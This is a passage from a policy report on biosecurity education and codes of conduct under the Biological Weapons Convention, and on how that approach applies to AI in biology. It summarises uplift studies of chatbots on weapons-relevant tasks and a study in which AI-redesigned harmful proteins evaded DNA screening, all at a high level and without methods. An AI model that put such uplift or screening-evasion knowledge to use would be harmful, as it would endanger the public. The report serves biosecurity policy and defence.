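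The history of those networks supports this argument. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb helped to found the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 and lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss arms control in private. The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures against nuclear testing, and researchers in St Louis measured radioactive strontium from fallout in children's baby teeth. These scientists clearly did more than teach. They gave governments technical advice, kept communication open between hostile states and produced evidence that the public could understand, though it is hard to say how much they contributed to the partial test ban of 1963.

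Biologists have done similar things. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, advised the US government against biological weapons before President Nixon renounced them in 1969. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note that individual scientists organised the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which led to restrictions on research. The meeting was mainly about accidental hazards, but it shows that biologists can organise to restrain their own work.

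The comparison fails in other ways. The physicists who built the bomb knew what it could do, whereas many life scientists have never heard of the BWC. They can hardly form a movement about a problem they don't know about, so education has to come first. Biology is also more scattered. The Arms Control Association noted in its report on the December 2005 meeting that each of the many fields relevant to the BWC had several professional societies, while the body overseeing the chemical weapons ban could work closely with a single international union of chemists. Meselson warned that biotechnology could spread the weapons themselves, putting the means of mass destruction "in a multitude of hands".

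The antinuclear scientists also had a clearer target. Governments openly owned and tested nuclear weapons, so campaigners could demand that they stop. Biological weapons are already illegal, and no government admits to wanting them. Biologists who campaigned would have to deal with suspected cheating, secretive defence programmes and their own colleagues' research. Asking for limits on one's own field is harder than asking a government to stop exploding bombs, and scientists who do so could lose their grants.

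### Advice to the British government

Revill returned to these questions in an essay for a competition run by the British Pugwash Group, part of the movement that the 2008 comparison brings to mind. Minehata and Revill (2010), in *Preventing the development and use of Biological Weapons in the 21st Century*, made seven recommendations to the next British government:

- reaffirm without qualification that Britain renounces biological and toxin weapons;
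- clarify the status of incapacitating biochemical agents, which some people call "non-lethal";
- make biodefence work as transparent and accountable as possible;
- seek agreement on how far states could confirm that others comply with the BWC;
- encourage scientists to take more responsibility for their work;
- promote bioethics and biosecurity teaching in universities;
- support safe and peaceful life science research around the world.

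Only two of the seven are mainly about making scientists more responsible or better taught. Minehata and Revill wanted the government to set an example that would encourage efforts from below. They argued that defensive research is legal, but that if a government hides its reasons for work that looks offensive, other states may suspect a weapons programme and start their own. Teaching university biologists about dual use does not reduce that risk. Scientists could, however, press for openness and advise on ways to check compliance, as physicists did for nuclear weapons.

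Minehata and Revill also warn that some ethical frameworks used in teaching conflict with the ban. They mention Michael Gross, who writes of "biodeterrence", and Larry May, who argues that just war theory cannot support a complete ban on such weapons unless it also bans bombs. They want analytical frameworks consistent with the prohibition. Yet they quote, with approval, the view that bioethics "does not give final answers". A course cannot easily be open-ended and also guarantee support for a treaty. It would be better to teach the ban as law, which students must obey, and let them argue about whether its justification is sound.

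### Three scientists

The value of each measure depends on whom it is meant to influence. For a scientist who has not noticed that a project could be misused, education is the obvious remedy, and an oath may help if somebody explains it. The Dutch experience suggests that a code on its own does less. The Netherlands told other BWC members in 2008 that its new code was mainly a way to help raise awareness. Three years later, one of the young researchers on the bird flu experiments there "never imagined" that a US advisory board would object to the paper, according to an account that Whitby and colleagues cite. The code had evidently not prepared this researcher for the dispute, though surprise at an official decision does not prove ignorance of dual use. Australia had warned in 2005 that codes would leave attitudes largely unchanged unless scientists learned about them.

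More teaching does little for a scientist who already knows the risk but is under pressure to publish. An oath gives that scientist a reason to hold back, but anyone who holds back alone may lose out to a rival who publishes. Some of the Swiss participants said that competition and the way institutions evaluate research discourage people from raising risks, and proposed that funders pay extra for projects that examine biosecurity. A code could help if it included the contact point and the protection for people who speak up that Freeman's paper described. Organised action could help most, because if a whole field pauses, as flu researchers did in 2012, nobody falls behind by waiting. Lehn's condition that everybody take the oath makes sense for the same reason.

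None of these measures is likely to stop a scientist who intends harm. Such a person can swear an oath and attend a course, and might learn something useful for that purpose. The measures can help only if colleagues recognise prohibited work and know where to report it. This may occasionally happen. Of the 46 Swiss participants, one had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse and another had turned down a collaboration because of the risk. Otherwise, stopping malicious scientists depends on laws, physical security and the police. If the scientist works for a secret state programme, even national law may not help, and the task is then to check whether states comply with the BWC.

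### The Tianjin Guidelines

Codes have outlasted the oath in BWC diplomacy. China, whose delegate had argued for national codes in 2005, proposed a model code in 2015 and developed it with Pakistan. The version that Whitby and colleagues reproduce from the 2016 review conference has nine elements, none specifically about educating scientists. A 2018 draft, which followed an international conference in Tianjin, added education and training as well as awareness of dual-use threats.

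Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, as the academies' network is now called, then turned the draft into the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists. They worked closely with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2022). Scientists from 21 countries took part in the discussions. The guidelines set out ten principles that institutions can use to write or improve their own codes. In Rappert's terms, the guidelines are aspirational, and breaking them has no consequences unless an employer, funder or government imposes some.

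China and Pakistan presented the guidelines to a BWC meeting in September 2021 and sought endorsement at the Ninth Review Conference, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* reported. Shortly before the conference, *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (Cicero, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) made the same appeal. The conference did not endorse them. It set up a working group to strengthen the convention and urged the group to finish preferably before the end of 2025.

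The working group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text that nearly everyone supports. It was still negotiating in August 2026, when CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) reported that delegates had difficulty formally agreeing even to wording they had already accepted informally. Outside the group, the co-chairs of a Southeast Asian workshop hosted by China and Malaysia in November 2025 endorsed the guidelines as "a practical model", in a summary published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2025).

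BWC endorsement would give lecturers an agreed text to teach from, but would not by itself oblige any scientist to follow it. Universities and funders can create that obligation without waiting for a BWC decision, by writing the principles into employment contracts and grant conditions. Freeman's 2005 paper listed both options.

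## How the approach carries over to AI in biology

Courses and codes for life scientists are based on the assumption that the people able to misuse biology are mostly biologists. AI could weaken that assumption in two ways. According to Sabra, Frieß and colleagues, large language models, which power chatbots, lower barriers by giving more people access to expert knowledge. Biological design tools, which predict or propose molecules such as proteins, instead extend what a capable person can do. The people who build these systems are also a new group to educate, and many have never worked in a laboratory.

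### What Revill has said about AI

Revill has written about AI mostly in passing. In *Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences*, Warmbrod, Revill and Connell (2020) treat it as one of three trends changing biology, alongside genetic technologies and nanotechnology. They add that biological weapons are not inevitable and that significant ones "will likely require considerable resources and expertise". In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) writes that AI, genome editing and other advances are putting more powerful technologies "in the hands of a growing number of actors". The rest of that article is about checking whether countries comply with the BWC, and Revill does not propose teaching AI developers.

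Digital Watch's *morning session*, an automatically generated summary of an online meeting, credits Revill with many more opinions on AI. It almost certainly mislabels the meeting as part of a conference held by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The subject and speakers match those of a 14 November 2023 meeting organised by the InterAcademy Partnership, the network of national science academies. The partnership's agenda, *Virtual Meeting on a Scientific Advisory Body* (2023), lists Revill as the morning's rapporteur, with ten minutes for observations.

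A rapporteur sums up what other people have said, so the points that the summary credits to Revill may not be his own. Several of them, such as the unreliability of biological data, also appear under an earlier speaker's name. Others may be his, including a warning that states should not leave their confidence-building declarations under the BWC to chatbots. A public record is unlikely to settle this because, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*, the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Applying Revill's approach to AI developers is therefore an inference from what he wrote about biologists.

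### UNIDIR's briefings

UNIDIR itself has done more on AI. It runs online briefings with the BWC's support unit. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) describes a November 2025 briefing on the abilities and risks of AI design tools. The next briefing, UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), took place in February and covered the most capable general-purpose models. Its speakers came from the EU's AI Office, the University of Cambridge and two organisations that work on AI safety, the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI. Neither briefing's list of speakers includes Revill or anyone from a company that develops frontier models. The February briefing was for BWC member states, so it educated their diplomats rather than the people who develop AI.

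In August 2026 UNIDIR held two more events alongside a session of the BWC working group (UNIDIR, 2026). The first covered how to design a scientific advisory body for the convention. At the second, speakers presented practical tools. RAND, a US research organisation, grades AI biological tools by risk so that governments can spot dangerous ones early without restricting all of them. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, offers free software that helps companies check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Speakers mentioned awareness-raising as one possible use of such tools, but it was closer to a by-product here than the main aim it had been for Revill in 2008.

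In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published on UNIDIR's website in November, Khotcholava (2026) argued that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel. None of these pages attributes its views to Revill.

### Tacit knowledge

Revill's most useful idea for thinking about AI comes from a different part of his work, a 2014 paper with Catherine Jefferson on tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain from experience and working with skilled colleagues. For example, a novice may read in a written method to continue once a cell culture looks healthy, but people learn to recognize a healthy culture only by seeing many of them.

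Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had money and trained scientists. Yet when its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo building in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill, partly because they lacked practical skill and partly because they had used a harmless vaccine strain. The case shows how far a group with qualified members can still be from a working weapon.

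Revill's *We're doomed!* (2017) criticises alarmist ways of framing the risk from chemical and biological weapons. This criticism fits with the argument about skill, because anyone who counts only published methods and cheap equipment leaves out skill and will overestimate the danger. Alarm is still hard to avoid completely. For example, a table by Warmbrod and colleagues lists "mind control" as a possible implication of AI for neuroscience.

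Sceptical assessments of what AI can do in biology can also go out of date. In February 2024, experts at a meeting in Trieste noted that protein design tools did not scale to more complex systems such as viruses, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024). By September 2025, scientists had used AI to design the genome of a virus that infects bacteria and had made such viruses in a laboratory, according to an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. These viruses do not infect people, but the work passed a limit that experts had described as current about a year and a half earlier.

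Whether AI weakens the barrier depends on which kind of tacit knowledge is missing. Some of it is advice that an experienced colleague could easily explain but nobody has written down, such as the likely reason an experiment keeps failing. A chatbot may be able to supply that. The rest is manual and visual skill, which reading does little to teach. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* similarly argues that a list of instructions from a chatbot is unlikely to be enough for a usable weapon, but that interactive training and laboratory automation might erode the barrier. However, the Trieste experts pointed out that robots need people who can program and repair them.

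### Studies of novices and experts

Chatbots are already good at giving the kind of advice that colleagues give one another. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, consists of questions about practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent.

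Good answers from an AI model do not necessarily make a novice competent. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the company's Claude Opus 4 model scored 63 per cent. The difference is large, but the exercise tested only written plans.

In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience do practical laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They spent several weeks on harmless tasks that together resembled part of the work of a virology laboratory. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks, which is not a meaningful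 difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

This is the best evidence that the barrier still held in mid-2025, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit on its main measure. The models are also more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the result is not a reliable guide to what a novice could do with a model released in late 2026.

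AI seems to benefit trained people more clearly. In a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in January 2026, Wiblin reports Anthropic research in which biologists with doctorates became meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI, and the effect grew with each generation of models. This may be because trained biologists already have the manual skills and can tell when a model is wrong. If so, biologists remain at least as important to prevention, since AI makes each of them more capable, including the rare one who intends harm.

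### Four premises

Revill's case for education depends on four premises: misuse requires training, the people who create the risk belong to a profession that educators can reach, they are unaware of the risk, and becoming aware of it changes what they do. The table gives a rough judgement of whether these premises hold for biologists and for three groups that AI makes more important. These judgements are this report's inferences, not Revill's.

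| Premise | Biologists | Builders of design tools | General-purpose AI companies | Untrained users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse takes training | They have it | Many have only the computing half | They sell expert advice to the public | They lack it, but AI supplies some |
| Educators can reach them | Yes, though they are numerous | Partly | Yes, easily | No |
| They are unaware | Often | Leading figures are not | No | Mostly beside the point |
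| Awareness changes conduct | Little evidence | Some examples | Only with tests and rules | Not if they intend harm |

The first premise has weakened but still partly holds. AI tools produce digital results, and as the Trieste experts noted, turning those into a physical substance takes laboratories, equipment and technically proficient people. A protein designer without laboratory skills would need a colleague who has them. That colleague may be the person most worth teaching, because he or she could ask what the protein is for. That opportunity would be lost if automation or better AI instruction made the colleague unnecessary.

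Biologists are easier to reach than the public, but there are many of them. Revill counted some 17,000 institutions that published on biology in 2022 alone, while arguing that they would be hard to inspect. Fewer people build design tools. Some of them work in biology departments, where an existing course could include them, but others trained in computer science and would never take a module on bioethics or biosafety. General-purpose AI companies are the easiest to reach, because only a handful develop the most capable models. Untrained users share no course, employer or professional body through which to reach them.

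AI companies are much more aware of dual-use risks than the British scientists who had never heard of the mousepox experiment. Zarka (2026), in *Revolution or Evolution*, notes that technology leaders have warned policymakers for several years that public AI tools might make dangerous weapons easier to develop. A lecture on dual use would tell these leaders little, but an individual engineer may know less and could be deciding what goes into a training dataset.

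More awareness could do harm among untrained users. Some of the European lecturers whom Mancini and Revill contacted in 2008 worried about giving a student harmful ideas, and that concern is stronger for a public campaign. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot has no interest in weapons and needs no instruction in avoiding them, and the few who intend harm already know that biology can be misused.

There is some evidence that awareness affects what model builders do. For safety reasons, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a genome model they released in 2025. Revill's approach is meant to encourage this kind of design decision, and the example is more concrete than anything in the surveys of biologists. But they released the model openly, so someone else with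 enough skill and data could train it further.

AI companies, like scientists under pressure to publish, may lose out to a rival if they hold back alone. Tests can help them turn a general worry into a specific decision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, after its tests, including the planning trial, could not rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make biological weapons. The company already knew of the general danger, but to act on it, it needed a measurement and a rule, set in advance, for what to do with the result.

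### The protein designers' commitments

In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published voluntary commitments that are the nearest thing to a code of conduct for builders of design tools. The signatories, who later numbered more than 170, promised not to do research likely to cause overall harm, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and to support better screening.

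The first promise, like the student Pugwash pledge, does little for a scientist who has not noticed a risk. The promise about suppliers is much better. It is specific, an outsider could in principle check it against a laboratory's invoices, and it works even if the scientist has misjudged the danger, because somebody else examines the order. Codes for AI developers would benefit from more promises of this kind. The Trieste experts listed codes of conduct as a topic for later work, but they mentioned fair access, transparency and AI tools that can explain their results, which would do little to prevent misuse directly.

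The commitments are also aspirational, and nobody audits the signatories. The signatures show that many leading protein designers knew about the problem and were willing to say so, but they don't show that the signatories changed suppliers. Many may already have been using companies that screened.

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known harmful proteins so that screening software often missed the DNA that encodes them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, it told the suppliers and helped them improve the software, but the improved versions still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The team also restricted access to the sensitive details, and IBBIS decides who may see them.

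This went far better than the mousepox case. The researchers expected the problem, looked for it deliberately and arranged a repair before they published. They could do so partly because there was a specific defence to repair and somebody responsible for it. Jackson and Ramshaw had neither in 1998. Nothing indicates that the 2024 commitments caused the work, though the signatories had promised to support work of this kind.

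### Awareness first, but not alone

Some experts on biological weapons still want to begin by raising awareness. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) consulted 13 experts using a Delphi process, a structured method for finding where a group agrees. The process included interviews, two rounds of surveys and two workshops. They then proposed four steps: raising awareness, setting up training and monitoring, making rules more adaptable, and strengthening treaties such as the BWC.

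Sabra and colleagues call the four steps "interdependent and equally important", so awareness comes first in order rather than in importance. The panel was small, with thirteen people, and the team did not require unanimity for consensus. The main limitation is that a Delphi process collects opinions, so it can show that experts favour raising awareness but not that awareness prevents misuse.

Revill's approach to education carries over best to computational biologists, who resemble his original audience, and the teaching method needs little change. A class could discuss whether to release a design tool openly, as earlier classes discussed whether to publish the mousepox paper. The best time to teach this is before students build anything, because a released model is as hard to withdraw as a published method.

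Safeguards against misuse by untrained users should not depend on those users' goodwill. AI companies can test models before release, refuse dangerous requests and limit the most sensitive functions to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. The Trieste experts recorded a concern, however, that controlled access could hold back international cooperation and beneficial uses, and developing countries have long worried that security measures will keep biotechnology from them. RAND's graded scale is a reasonable response because it allows strict limits on a few tools and none on most.

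DNA suppliers are a second checkpoint, and they can stop a customer who has never heard of a code of conduct. However, their screening relies heavily on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, so it can miss new ones. Revill has pointed out a similar problem with using a list of agents to verify the BWC, since any list will miss some new agents. The treaty's general purpose criterion avoids this problem because it covers agents by their purpose, but a supplier cannot tell a customer's purpose from a DNA sequence.

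Under a voluntary system, a malicious buyer can also look for a supplier that does not screen. Legal requirements could close that gap, but they have not been stable. In April 2024, a month after the protein designers made their promise, the US government published a framework that would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace it. Even the original version would not have bound private buyers without federal funding.
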